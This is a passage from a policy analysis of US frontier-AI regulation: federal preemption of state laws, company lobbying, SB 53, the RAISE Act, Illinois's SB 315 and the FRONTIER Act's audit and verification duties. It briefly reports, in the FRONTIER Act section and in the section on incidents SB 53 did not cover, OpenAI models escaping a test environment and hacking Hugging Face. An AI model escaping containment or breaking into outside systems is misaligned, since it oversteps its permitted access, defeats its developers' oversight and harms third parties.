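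OpenAI offered a voluntary arrangement in return for relief from state law, more openly than any developer had in the letters about SB 1047. Seven months earlier, it had opposed that bill, arguing in part that the rules should be federal. The federal policy it now described would have overridden state rules without replacing them with binding federal ones.

The offer had some value, since federal testers can draw on secret knowledge of weapons that no state agency has, and many of the 781 bills had little to do with catastrophic risk. But OpenAI had already agreed in August 2024 to let the US AI Safety Institute test its models before release, so it was largely offering to continue what it already did.

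A purely voluntary exchange also seems hard to sustain. If Congress overrode state laws for every developer, a company could benefit without joining the partnership. If Congress overrode them only for members, companies would have a strong reason to join, but a member could threaten to leave whenever the government asked for something burdensome.

Google asked for preemption and "a unified national framework for frontier AI models", wording that leaves open whether the framework would be binding. Meta asked for "federal preemption of state laws that conflict with the Administration's pro-innovation agenda". That request is broad because state laws normally give way when they conflict with federal law, whereas Meta's wording would have made them give way to a president's policy, which can change without a vote. In the passages that Obsolete quotes, neither company offered anything in exchange.

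Anthropic did not ask for preemption. Its submission focused on government testing of models for national security risks, export controls on chips, and security at AI laboratories.

Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm that had fought SB 1047, wanted a federal law that "preempts state-specific restrictions on model development". TechNet, a trade association, suggested a moratorium on state laws about developing frontier models "until national standards are adopted". TechNet's members include OpenAI, Google, Meta, Amazon and Anthropic, but Anthropic left this request out of its own letter, so TechNet's letter is not reliable evidence of what each member asked for.

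### Altman on licensing

OpenAI supported binding federal rules before it sought a voluntary framework. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, Sam Altman proposed a federal agency that would license the most capable models and could withdraw a company's licence if it broke the agency's safety standards. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* also reports that OpenAI openly advocated licensing that year. Altman's proposal was stricter than SB 1047, which would not have required officials to approve models in advance.

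Altman testified again in May 2025, before a different Senate committee. He told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for American leadership in AI. He wanted a single, light-touch federal framework, and said it was hard to imagine complying with fifty different sets of rules.

People may change their minds about licensing for good reasons. A licensing agency could be slow or could protect established companies from new ones, and by 2025 Chinese developers looked much closer to American ones than they had two years before. According to CSIS, the federal government had also come to worry about overregulation and was actively opposing state rules on frontier AI.

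Altman preferred federal to state regulation in both testimonies, but in 2023 he wanted the federal government to have the power to stop a release, and in 2025 he did not. A legislator who had opposed SB 1047 because OpenAI favoured strict federal rules would have had reason to feel misled.

### Ten years without state laws

In spring 2025, House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a large budget bill. It came with no federal safety duties, so frontier developers would have faced less regulation overall. TechNet, by contrast, had suggested tying the length of a moratorium to the arrival of national standards.

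Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, opposed the moratorium in a *New York Times* essay that June. He argued that ten years was far too long for a technology changing so quickly, and wanted Congress to make developers publish their safety policies and test results. He wrote that such a federal standard could then supersede state laws, but he objected to removing those laws first, with no federal plan to replace them.

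On 1 July the Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) credits Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, with forcing the vote. The margin exaggerates the opposition, since even Ted Cruz, the moratorium's leading supporter in the Senate, voted to remove it once it was clearly going to fail. But the defeat showed that preemption could not pass with nothing offered in return. Later that year, the administration failed to get preemption into a second bill.

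### OpenAI's letter to Newsom

With no help from Congress, OpenAI turned to California, where the legislature was considering SB 53, Wiener's second bill. In August 2025 OpenAI wrote to Newsom asking the state to harmonise its rules with those of other governments. It suggested that California treat a developer as complying with state requirements if the developer had signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI or made a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency.

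This is substituted compliance, in which meeting one standard counts as obeying another law. It is common in finance, where a regulator may accept that a foreign bank already follows comparable rules at home. It works when the two sets of rules protect people about equally well and somebody enforces the one the company chooses.

OpenAI's two alternatives differ a good deal on this point. Signing the European code is voluntary, but the code sets out a way to comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding and carries fines. A developer that signed it would still have owed duties to a regulator, but Californians would have had to rely on officials in Brussels to notice a breach.

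No such law backed the federal agreements. OpenAI had an agreement with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute. CAISI tests models only with the developer's consent and cannot penalise a developer. If California had accepted that agreement in place of its own requirements, OpenAI could have met a legal duty through a voluntary commitment. California would have had no control over the agreement's terms, and a later federal administration could have loosened them.

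OpenAI asked for the agreement itself to count as compliance, which went further than avoiding duplicate paperwork required. It could fairly say that avoiding duplication was its aim, and three governments that want the same incident report could agree on one form. But a state can accept a report written for someone else and still keep its power to punish a false one.

The August letter therefore repeated the March proposal on a smaller scale. It proposed that voluntary cooperation with the federal government earn developers relief from one state's rules, rather than from every state's.

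### Acting without Congress

In November 2025 Trump declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" for AI, according to Jung's *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (2026). He issued Executive Order 14365 on 11 December. The order threatened states' broadband money and called for a Justice Department task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws in court, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

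The order is close to what Meta had requested nine months earlier, since it targeted state laws for conflicting with the administration's policy. That doesn't show that Meta was responsible, because the administration had its own reasons and many allies who wanted the same thing. The order required nothing from developers in return. Broadband Breakfast reported that "the tech industry" welcomed it, but that phrase is too vague to establish any one developer's position. xAI's position is clearer because it challenged Colorado's AI law in court.

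Colorado's attorney general threatened to sue over the executive order. Attorneys general from 22 other states and the District of Columbia, two of them Republicans, objected to a separate effort by the Federal Communications Commission to override state AI laws. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal regulation would implicitly displace a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflicted. The privacy group EPIC objected to the proposal, as it had to the executive order.

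The administration also kept asking Congress to act. On 20 March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Matt Schruers, speaking for CCIA rather than any one of its members, said the framework showed how urgent American leadership was, and warned that rules "not calibrated for risk may invite legal challenge", as Broadband Breakfast reported. EPIC called the framework "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems".

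In early June, Trump signed another order, which set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. By then, CAISI was working with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, also on a voluntary basis. The government had much of the cooperation that OpenAI had offered in March 2025, while state laws remained in force. Developers evidently did not need preemption as an incentive to cooperate, which weakens the case that Congress had to grant it in return.

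### A three-year freeze in return for audits

Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026) reports that policy analysts at a Washington event in May said major technology firms were increasingly lobbying Congress for federal standards that would override state laws. The companies had a reason to hurry, since preemption becomes harder as states pass more laws, according to Andy Jung, a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom. He said there is then more to displace, and each law has people who want to keep it.

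On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft called the Great American AI Act. Unlike the moratorium, it combined preemption of state law with new federal requirements for developers. For three years, states could not enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but they could still regulate how people used the models. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish safety frameworks and hire licensed auditors to check every six months that they were following them. The auditors would have full access to records, staff and systems, and each violation could carry a penalty of up to $1 million per day.

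Apart from the audits, the exchange would have placed fairly little extra burden on developers. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the duty to publish a framework, review it yearly and disclose material changes within 30 days closely matched existing state laws. For a developer subject to those laws, the main change would have been following one federal version of the duty instead of several state versions.

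The draft would have overridden some state laws that it did not duplicate. According to a document from Trahan's office that Roll Call cited, these included a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and part of another California law on watermarks. The draft would also have "federalized" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, but it did not distinguish federalizing a law from preempting it.

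Trahan answered critics by saying that states would help enforce the federal rules. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026), state attorneys general could opt in to receive the companies' confidential reports and would share enforcement with the federal attorney general. Her office called this "a single standard backed by multiple enforcers" and compared it to the Clean Air Act. Shared enforcement addresses the risk that an administration friendly to the companies might not enforce the law, but it does not help a state that wants a stricter rule. The Clean Air Act is an awkward comparison because it generally lets states set tighter limits for factories and power plants.

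More than 200 state legislators asked Congress to remove the freeze. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) counted 104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and an independent. The signers also doubted that the freeze would stay within its stated limits, predicting that "the tech industry will almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court", as Broadband Breakfast quoted them. A law forbidding companies to offer an unsafe chatbot to children regulates use, but a developer could argue that the law regulates development because the only way to comply is to train the model differently.

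Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI thought the draft was the best federal framework yet proposed, but he opposed it because he judged that its sweeping preemption made it "net-negative as written" (*Congress Should Do Something*, 2026). This is a useful test for any such exchange, since good federal duties do not help if the state protections they displace were worth more. According to Broadband Breakfast, the draft's audits and its freeze would both have lapsed after three years, so Congress would at least have had to reconsider the exchange.

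In its proposal that June, Anthropic said what it would want in return for preemption. OpenAI, Google and Meta had asked for national rules a year earlier, but their requests were too general to show whether they would accept audits every six months in exchange.

### Section 9(b) of the FRONTIER Act

Seven weeks later, on 23 July 2026, the sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, with narrower preemption and stronger duties than their earlier proposal. Erin Houchin, a Republican co-sponsor, pointed out in the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) that an advanced AI system had just broken out of its developer's testing environment.

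The bill requires every company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations to publish a report on each new model's capabilities and risks, and to report serious safety incidents. A developer that has also earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years must publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire an outside auditor every year. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending must also retain an independent verification organisation, a private body that the government licenses.

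The auditor would check whether the company did what it promised in its framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass easily. The verification organisation would judge whether the precautions are good enough, which the bill defines as making a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. It could see unredacted records at any time and would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours if it found an imminent catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department would also set minimum requirements for the frameworks. All of this would be mandatory, unlike the voluntary partnership OpenAI proposed in March 2025.

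The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would also give developers some protection. Emergency orders from the Secretary of Commerce would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Each final order would lapse after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding. Officials could raise the size thresholds by regulation, which would free companies from duties, but could not lower them.

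Section 9(b) would preempt "new substantive obligations" in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting. States would keep their generally applicable laws, their rules for businesses and people who use AI, their protections for children, and control over what their agencies buy. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the laws targeted for preemption.

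The word "new" might cover only duties that a state creates after the federal law passes, which would spare all three of those statutes. The summary shows that the sponsors meant to displace them, but judges look first at the text, and California would have strong reason to argue for the narrower reading.

This clause leaves the states more power than the June draft did. As the sponsors describe it, section 9(b) would stop a state from ordering a second audit but would not clearly stop it from forbidding a release. California's law on training-data summaries would probably survive, since it is not about catastrophic risk. The toughest duty in SB 1047, to hold back a model that posed an unreasonable risk, might also survive, because it is not a disclosure, an audit or an incident report. A developer would surely reply that such a law conflicted with the federal scheme as a whole, and a court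 might agree.

The table shows how the terms changed from OpenAI's proposal onwards.

| Proposal | What states would lose | What frontier developers would owe |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's submission, March 2025 | AI bills from which developers sought relief | Voluntary cooperation with the federal government |
| Moratorium, 2025 | Most AI regulation, for ten years | Nothing |
| Executive Order 14365, December 2025 | Some broadband money; laws successfully challenged in court | Nothing |
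| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Laws on developing models, for three years | Published frameworks and audits every six months |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports | Published frameworks, yearly audits, outside verification for the largest |
| Trahan's revision, November 2026 | Only duties weaker than the federal ones | The FRONTIER Act's duties, with more reporting |

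Safety groups welcomed the change. Bullock, who had judged the June draft harmful on balance, now called the bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". His praise appears in *What They're Saying*, a release from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office that quotes supporters from nine organisations. All nine are research institutes or advocacy groups, and none is an AI developer or technology trade association. The office chose whom to quote, so the list is weak evidence of who privately liked the bill. Still, a sponsor who had OpenAI's or Google's endorsement would probably have wanted to include it.

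Some of those supporters still wanted changes. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which works on auditing, asked that state laws stay in force until their federal replacements were ready. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027 and section 9(b) took effect the same day, the Commerce Department would have until 28 August to write the minimum requirements for frameworks, and developers would have until 1 March 2028 to publish their frameworks and hire their first auditors. For up to a year, states could not enforce their own rules on these subjects and the main federal duties would not yet apply.

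Congress could fix the timing by adding one sentence that delays section 9(b) until the first audits are complete. A developer that wanted national rules, and not just relief from state ones, would have no reason to oppose the delay. The bill also gave whistleblowers no way to report a violation, as Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* pointed out.

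### One audit or two

Trahan's November revision would replace section 9(b) with floor preemption, which leaves stricter state laws in force. For example, if federal law required an audit once a year, a state could still require the largest developers to hire an outside auditor every six months, as the June draft would have required nationally.

Under section 9(b) as introduced, the state could not enforce its requirement, because the requirement is a substantive obligation about auditing. If the state had passed it before Congress acted, the argument about the word "new" would have to be settled first. The developer would face one audit a year. The state's attorney general could opt in to receive the report and could sue for up to $1 million a day if a developer skipped the federal audit, but could not ask for a second audit.

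With one audit a year instead of two, the public would lose time in detecting violations. Suppose the audit takes place in January, and in February the developer quietly stops running a test that its framework requires. The next auditor would find out eleven months later. A second audit in July would reveal the change after five months, perhaps before the company releases its next model.

Under floor preemption, the state's law would stay in force because it is more protective than the federal law, and the developer would have to obey both. The developer would need two audits a year if the state counted the federal audit as one of the two it requires, and three if the state insisted on its own auditors.

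The industry's complaint about a patchwork of state rules becomes serious when more states require audits. If three states each required two, a developer would face seven a year, counting the federal one, and its safety staff would spend much of their time answering similar questions from different auditors. If the three states accepted the federal report and shared a single second audit, the total would be two. Congress could provide for this by letting states require additional audits but not repeat one that a qualified auditor has already done. This form of substituted compliance would be more defensible than OpenAI's because one binding audit would replace another.

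A harder case is a state law that is stricter in one way and laxer in another. The FRONTIER Act forbids a developer to hire an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other. Suppose a state requires audits twice a year but lets auditors own shares in the companies they examine. A court comparing the laws provision by provision would keep the state's audit schedule. A court comparing the laws as a whole would have to decide whether more frequent but less independent audits made the state law more or less protective, and judges could disagree.

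Whatever the court decided, the developer would still need the yearly federal audit by an independent firm, so the public would have at least the protection the federal law provided. Companies would bear most of the uncertainty, because they might have to pay for an audit that a court later found unnecessary.

Even without a floor, the state could also get around section 9(b) through its own purchasing, which it would still control. It could refuse to buy AI services from developers that did not submit to two audits a year. A large state buys enough software for this to matter, but a developer that did not care about government customers could ignore it.

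Section 9(b) would bar the requirements in Utah's failed HB 286 to publish a safety plan and report incidents. It would allow the bill's child protection plan, as a protection for children. HB 286 would have required that plan from large developers whose chatbots had at least a million monthly users and were likely to attract minors. Section 9(b) would probably also allow whistleblowers' right to sue, which is outside the three areas it bars. If federal law instead set a minimum standard, Utah could enact every part of the bill that went beyond it.

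### Responses to the floor

Trahan announced the change on 19 November, about two weeks after Democrats won both chambers of Congress. She released a new summary without a full text, and Obernolte had not agreed to the revision. According to a Politico report described by Lau and colleagues, she also planned to expand safety incident reporting and require disclosures and audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement.

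The revision removes most of what the industry hoped to gain from a federal law. Developers would take on every federal duty and still have to comply with any stricter state law. They would benefit somewhat where state rules were weaker or merely different, but companies most wanted to escape the strict laws.

At the panel on 1 December, Schruers did not reject the floor outright. "Preemption for its own sake is not really an objective," Keith quotes him as saying. He said the important question was whether the country had a harmonised national approach. Taken at face value, his position allows a floor if the states coordinate, as in the example where two audits satisfy everybody. But he also wanted a standard that companies could follow in all fifty states, which a floor cannot guarantee.

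Schruers's more practical objection to compulsory audits of any kind was that legislators should first define what an audit would measure. He suggested borrowing from established bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. His objection is fair when applied to the yearly audit in the FRONTIER Act, which would check a company against a framework it had largely written itself. It is also an argument for delay, because writing an international standard can take years.

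Alan Butler of EPIC, on the same panel, wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections in federal law. Courts could then resolve direct conflicts between state and federal law as they ordinarily do. If Congress did this well, the dispute over whether federal law should be only a floor would matter less, since few states would have reason to go further. This approach would also address the complaint about fifty sets of rules, though with stronger protections than the industry had asked for.

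OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta do not appear to have taken public positions on the floor by early December. The floor would fit easily with Anthropic's terms from June, since the company's main worry about preemption was that a weak federal law might displace stronger state ones. Anthropic could still find the July bill too weak, because it had asked for fines that rise with a developer's worldwide revenue, and the bill's maximum fines are fixed.

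In 2025, Google, Meta and OpenAI asked for federal preemption of state AI laws. A federal floor would not give them this, because states could still set stricter rules. OpenAI called for mandatory national rules in September 2026, so its March 2025 submission may no longer be a good guide to what it would accept.

A federal floor would make a company's motives easier to judge than the earlier bills did. Under the July version, a developer could support the federal duties either because it thought them necessary or because they came with relief from California and New York laws. A floor would remove most of that relief, so a developer that still lobbied for the bill would largely be doing so because it wanted the duties themselves or wanted to impose them on its rivals.

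None of them has had to choose yet. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows no action on the bill since the day it was introduced and referred to two House committees. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January, it will expire, and Trahan would have to introduce her version as a new bill.

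## Which binding rules developers came to support

After Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, California, New York and Illinois all passed laws on catastrophic risks from frontier models. OpenAI now says it has supported all three, and Anthropic endorsed California's before it passed. Supporting a law is stronger evidence of a developer's intentions if the law requires more than the developer's safety framework already promises. Timing also matters, because an endorsement made after the final vote cannot have helped pass the bill.

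### How SB 53 makes a framework enforceable

Newsom signed SB 53, Wiener's second bill, in September 2025. Its main requirements apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework, which the statute calls a "frontier AI framework". It must cover ten topics, including which capabilities would make a model dangerous, the safeguards against them, the use of outside testers and the security of unreleased weights. According to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the bill sets no particular standards on any of these topics. A developer must explain whether and how it manages catastrophic risks, but a modest answer is enough to comply.

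The law requires a developer to publish, with each new model, a summary of the risk assessments it carried out under its framework. The developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance with the framework, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. The penalty clause, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California Statutes* (2026), allows a fine of up to $1 million per violation for a developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework".

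Suppose a developer promises in its framework that outside experts will test every new model for its ability to help with biological weapons, then releases one without those tests. Before SB 53, a prosecutor would probably have had to show that the promise misled consumers or investors. Now the state's Attorney General only has to show that the developer broke it. If the developer also announced that the tests had taken place, that could be a second violation.

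Developers can still change their promises. After a material change, a company must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but the law gives no official the power to reject it. The developer in the example could delete the outside tests from its framework and then lawfully release the model. The fines are also small. Even for a developer that just reaches the revenue threshold, a $1 million fine is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue.

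In an early dispute over SB 53, a watchdog group claimed in February 2026 that OpenAI had broken the law by departing from its own framework with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI wrote in the model's safety report that extra safeguards were necessary only when a high cyber risk came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI replied that the model had not shown such autonomy, citing proxy tests and the judgement of its own experts.

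Under a purely voluntary framework, OpenAI would have made the final decision about what its text meant and how capable its model was. The Attorney General can take both questions to court under SB 53. But the law also gives company lawyers a reason to draft vaguely, because a breach is easier to prove when the promise is precise.

### What California left out

SB 1047 would have required developers to withhold a dangerous model, to be able to shut one down, and to pay damages if their carelessness contributed to a catastrophe. SB 53 requires none of this. The new law also lacks SB 1047's yearly audit and its identity checks on customers of large computing clusters. Under SB 53, developers have 15 days to report most incidents, where SB 1047 would have given them 72 hours. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell the authorities within 24 hours.

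The July 2025 version of SB 53 was stricter. It included independent audits starting in 2030, late enough for an auditing industry to develop. By September, legislators had dropped the audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. They had also let developers report the risks of internally used models to the state in confidence instead of publishing their assessments. The committee said these changes were meant to address opponents' concerns.

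SB 53 was close to what Anthropic had asked for in 2024. It fully met three requests that the legislature had rejected at the time: 15 days to report an incident, no identity checks for computing customers, and no catch-all category of harm. It largely met a fourth by limiting whistleblower protections to employees who work on serious safety risks and excluding contractors. It was weaker than Anthropic's proposal in one respect, because it creates no liability for a catastrophe.

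Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, three days after the last major amendments. Anthropic (2025) wrote that the requirements "would formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow". It also wanted the law to require more detail about developers' tests and to let regulators update the rules, but it did not ask for the audits to be restored.

Anthropic argued that without the law, developers of increasingly powerful models would face growing pressure to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes in order to compete. The law could therefore matter even though it appears to have changed nothing. A company may sincerely want a law that makes such cuts harder for everyone, including its own future management.

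OpenAI was less supportive of SB 53 before it passed. OpenAI (2025) asked California to accept federal agreements or the European code in place of its own requirements, and urged the state to exempt smaller developers from rules that larger companies could more easily bear. Legislators had largely addressed the concern about smaller developers in July, when they added the $100 million revenue threshold. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI did not support SB 53 until after Newsom had signed it. When OpenAI later listed SB 53 among the laws it had supported, it did not mention that its support came after the signing.

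Trade associations represented Google and Meta at least partly. CCIA and TechNet said they would oppose SB 53 unless legislators amended it, although the committee warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions after the bill changed in September.

### The incident that SB 53 did not cover

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI disclosed the incident itself. The Next Web, citing Politico, reported that California's disclosure rules did not cover the incident.

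This is partly because the September 2025 text counts losing control of a model as a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The July 2025 version had also counted "damage to rights in money or property". If that wording had survived, OpenAI might have had to report the hack, depending on what losses Hugging Face could show. Legislators narrowed the definition, among other changes, to satisfy the bill's opponents.

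On 21 August 2026 OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for serious incidents, such as breaking into another organisation's systems, and strengthen protections against cyberattacks and escapes throughout development. This would have been a substantial new duty, because SB 53 mostly requires developers to describe what they do. Nathan Calvin, who had followed OpenAI's dealings over the bill, found the company's claim to have supported it "a little funny". He still welcomed the request, because many policymakers are surprised that a model can be dangerous before its release.

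Within three weeks, OpenAI said it had expanded its monitoring of models that use tools during training and evaluation. So even here it asked legislators for something close to what it was already doing, though the practice was new. It also made the request in the last days of the legislative session, when there was little time for amendments.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version would have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to SB 53. The amendments removed the ban, which was the only duty that could have stopped a release, and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, but kept a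 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the amended law.

OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed more openly in Illinois. In spring 2026 OpenAI supported SB 3444, which would have limited developers' liability for critical harms, meaning the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in property damage. The limit would have applied to developers that had published safety and transparency reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Anthropic opposed the bill and backed SB 3261, which would have required developers to publish plans for public safety and child protection, with outside audits.

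If a terrorist group had used a model to make a weapon that killed 200 people, SB 3444 would have blocked a negligence suit by the victims' families, provided the developer had been merely careless and had published its reports. The public would have lost a remedy in return for documents that most large developers had already published. Under SB 53, by contrast, publishing a framework exposes the developer to penalties for departing from it.

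A defender of SB 3444 could reply that the protection would encourage disclosure and take little from victims, who already struggle to prove that a model's developer, and not the person who misused it, was responsible for their loss. But if such suits are so unlikely to succeed, developers have little need for the protection.

Neither bill became the state's main law. On 6 July 2026 Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes as modelled largely on the California and New York statutes. Its main addition is a yearly independent audit, which the law firm Latham & Watkins calls the first such requirement in the United States. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law, Becoming First State to Mandate Independent Third-Party* (2026), the act takes effect in January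 2027 and the audits begin a year later.

An engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, from before its final passage, sets out how the audits would work. The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer may restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read them on its premises. The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any material departures, and assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

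In the earlier example of a developer that skipped its promised biological tests, California might never find out unless an employee spoke up. An Illinois auditor would be looking for this kind of broken promise but, as with the FRONTIER Act's yearly audit, could not object if the framework had never promised the tests. Missing an audit or breaking the framework can cost a developer up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one.

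SB 315 also allows substituted compliance, but on stricter terms than OpenAI had sought from California. Illinois can accept a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of its own rules only if the federal standard is roughly as strict and requires independent audits. A developer that chooses this route and then fails to meet the federal standard violates state law, so even non-binding federal guidance would bind a developer that chose to follow it.

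OpenAI says it supported SB 315 and also supports independent audits in a Massachusetts bill. This is the clearest case of a developer backing requirements that go beyond its own framework, which leaves outside evaluation largely to the company's discretion. The audits may be cheap for a company of OpenAI's size, but they reduce its control over who judges its record.

### OpenAI's statement of September 2026

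On 9 September, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer made the company's broadest case yet for binding rules, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). He wrote that AI-accelerated AI development "demands more than voluntary commitments" and called for mandatory federal rules based on what models can do, including common tests, independent assessment, incident reporting and stronger cybersecurity. He acknowledged that frontier developers "largely set their own rules" and described the current arrangement as a fragmented system of private governance.

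Unlike OpenAI's March 2025 submission, the September statement does not ask Congress to override state laws, and it says states should keep raising their standards until Congress acts. Lehane still wanted developers to work on voluntary standards in the meantime, but said these should complement federal safeguards, not replace them.

The statement was less specific about what OpenAI would accept. Lehane expected to support federal bills that "materially" raised the safety bar, even if OpenAI would have designed them differently. He named none, although the FRONTIER Act had been before the House since July. Press accounts sometimes made the demands sound stricter than they were. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, lists compulsory alignment tests before deployment among them. Lehane wrote that OpenAI had introduced such a test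 for its own Astra model, but he did not ask Congress to require one.

Lehane also endorsed four California bills, and most of the duties in them fall on other businesses:

- SB 813 creates a process for the state to designate independent organisations that can assess AI risks.
- AB 1405 makes AI auditors register with the state and meet standards of independence.
- AB 1864 requires companies that make synthetic DNA, or equipment for making it, to screen for biological threats.
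- SB 1119 requires companion chatbots to have age checks, parental controls, risk assessments and independent audits to protect children.

Only SB 1119 would directly impose major duties on OpenAI. The two auditing laws do not require developers to have an audit, as Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains. From 2029, auditors must register before auditing compliance with California's AI laws. They may not review their own earlier work, and must keep their reports for at least ten years. A developer that chooses to be audited may find it easier to limit its liability if its system causes harm. This is a milder incentive than the one in SB 3444, because an outsider would at least have examined the developer's controls.

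The auditing laws could matter more later, because a state needs qualified auditors before it can make audits compulsory. Legislators had delayed SB 53's audits until 2030, citing the lack of such auditors. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* quotes Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, as saying that industry cannot be left to "grade its own homework". On 18 September Newsom ordered agencies to speed up parts of SB 813 and AB 1405, and raised the possibility of placing independent verifiers inside frontier companies.

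The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both auditing bills. It argued that California would be creating its own standards while national and international ones were still developing, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI gave its formal endorsement after the legislature passed all four bills, and Newsom signed the two auditing bills the same day.

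Lehane said that OpenAI had not endorsed some of the four bills in the past and had reconsidered because of the recent jump in AI capabilities. NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models*, a report from the news agency AFP, makes the stronger claim that OpenAI had lobbied against some of them. Neither account names the bills.

The nearest documented case is AB 1064, an earlier bill on the same subject as SB 1119, which would have required chatbot safeguards for minors. In October 2025 the Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan accused OpenAI of lobbying against it in *OpenAI Announces “Erotica” for ChatGPT Days After Lobbying Against Child Safety Legislation* (2025). On SB 1119, TechNet, one of OpenAI's trade associations, raised concerns about overlap with an existing chatbot law. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom Before Kids’ AI Chatbot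 Safety*, citing Politico, reports that Altman tried to speak to Newsom shortly before the bill passed to influence it. That does not show that he wanted to defeat it, and OpenAI (2026) told Newsom in a letter of 28 August that it strongly supported the bill. The record supports the claim that OpenAI opposed an earlier children's chatbot bill, but does not establish which of the four bills it had lobbied against.

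The change may also have had reasons other than new capabilities. The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* noted that OpenAI's models had recently hacked Hugging Face and that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. Supporting regulation could reassure investors as well as legislators.

### Europe's law and its voluntary code

OpenAI lobbied on binding rules in Europe before most of the American bills existed. In June 2023 TIME reported on documents in which the company urged European officials to soften the draft AI Act. OpenAI argued in 2022 that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 should not automatically count as high-risk, a category with much stricter duties. TIME's report came a month after Altman asked the US Senate for a licensing agency.

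The two positions are compatible in principle, since a company can want licences for the most dangerous future models and still object to heavy obligations on a model like GPT-3, which is risky in some uses and harmless in most. But OpenAI presented only the request for strict rules to American senators, while privately arguing to European officials that a strict category should not apply to its current product.

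The final AI Act put general-purpose models in a category of their own, with extra duties for the most powerful. In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice that developers can use to show they meet these duties. Its safety chapter requires signatories to write a framework, assess risks, submit reports to the EU's AI Office and report serious incidents. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed the code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the act.

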